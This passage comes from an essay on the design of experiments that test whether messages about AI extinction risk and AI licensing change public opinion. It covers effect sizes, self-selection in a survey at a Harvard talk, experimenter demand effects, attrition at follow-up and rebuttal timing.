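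Wilson also interprets his effect sizes as a moderate impact on concern (Cohen's *f* = 0.23) and a somewhat smaller one on support (*f* = 0.18). Cohen's *f* measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's mind. With 25 readers per text, chance alone would produce an *f* of about 0.18 even if all four worked equally well.

His highest support score came from a story about gradually losing control of AI, in which a character proposes regulating every AI company. This doesn't show that the proposal raised support, because the story also took the longest to read and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

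### A talk at Harvard

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 avoided some of these mistakes by asking the audience for their opinions before and after the event, instead of asking whether their opinions had changed. Greg Kestin, who led the conversation, wrote up the results with Nate Soares, who gave the talk. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI.

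The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move between the midpoints of these ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys gave the same estimate both times.

Self-selection affected the results twice. People had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before it began 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That left almost no room for an increase, and the figure afterwards was 96%. The audience also chose whether to answer the surveys. About 180 people came, and 40 of them completed only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second survey, the remaining answers would exaggerate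 the talk's effect.

A ticket lottery would have provided a control group. The organisers could have surveyed everyone who applied, given seats to a random half, and surveyed everyone again the next day. The result would apply only to people who wanted to go, but it would show how the event affected them.

Researchers should also ask participants, before the experiment begins, how familiar they are with the subject. In the survey, 60% of the 15 people who said they had known only a little about it raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did. But people rated their familiarity only after the event, so the talk may have affected those ratings.

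### People who try to please the researcher

The Harvard audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Participants who guess an experiment's hypothesis may give answers that confirm it, which researchers call a demand effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from recent evidence that the impact is probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

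A direct way to check for demand effects is to tell some participants the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, with more than 12,000 people, and found that it made little difference to their answers. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) got the same result with 2,254 people in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. But *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which pooled 52 studies, found that such hints moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 SD on average. The effect varied widely, and in some settings answers might move the other way.

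Demand effects matter more than usual in an experiment that is looking for an effect of 0.1 SD. Here they would probably differ between arms, which would distort the comparison. Someone who has just read a case for licensing can easily guess that the researchers hope she will support it, while someone who has read only a warning has fewer clues. This bias would make remedies look more effective than they are.

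Mixing the AI message with texts on other subjects, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did, would make the purpose harder to guess. The researchers could also measure how far experimenter demand, the pressure to give the answers researchers seem to want, could move responses. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed the researchers wanted and used the results to set limits on this effect. Across 11 standard tasks, the limits averaged 0.13 SD. If a remedy raised support by less than the limit measured in the new experiment, demand could explain the whole increase.

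### After some weeks, and after opponents reply

The researchers should question everyone again after about four weeks, because campaigners need an effect that lasts until a vote. The delay also reduces demand effects, since people feel less pressure to please a researcher whose message they read a month ago. An effect that disappears is harder to interpret than one that lasts, because participants may have forgotten the message, as *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* points out.

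*Dynamic Persuasion* (Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a single news article or video could still affect policy views a week later. One video in favour of breaking up big technology companies raised the average number of companies that viewers wanted to break up. The increase was 0.49 at first and 0.23 after a week. However, only 38% and 54% of participants in the two experiments on this subject took the second survey.

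If an effect of 0.1 SD halves to 0.05 by the second survey, detecting it takes 6,280 people per arm. With 54% returning, the researchers would have to start with about 11,600 per arm. The 18,300-person experiment could show whether an effect of 0.1 SD had lasted in full, provided it combined the four remedies, but it would probably miss one that had halved. Paying people more for the second survey may be a better use of money than recruiting more of them for the first.

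At the follow-up, half the participants in each arm would read an opponent's reply before answering, such as an argument that licensing protects the largest companies from competition and lets China take the lead. The other half would read something unrelated.

Reading how a licence would work may help people resist the reply. But naming a policy also gives opponents a target, and if they turn readers against it, solution aversion could weaken concern about AI as well. A second reply that disputes the danger and ignores the policy would help show which part of the message people had stopped believing.

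Timing affects how effective the reply looks. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports that fact-checks, which are also replies to an earlier message, change beliefs immediately but often lose their influence quickly. A reply read a minute before the final questions would therefore have an unfair advantage over a warning read a month earlier. Some participants should get the reply straight after the original message, so that both have the same four weeks to fade.
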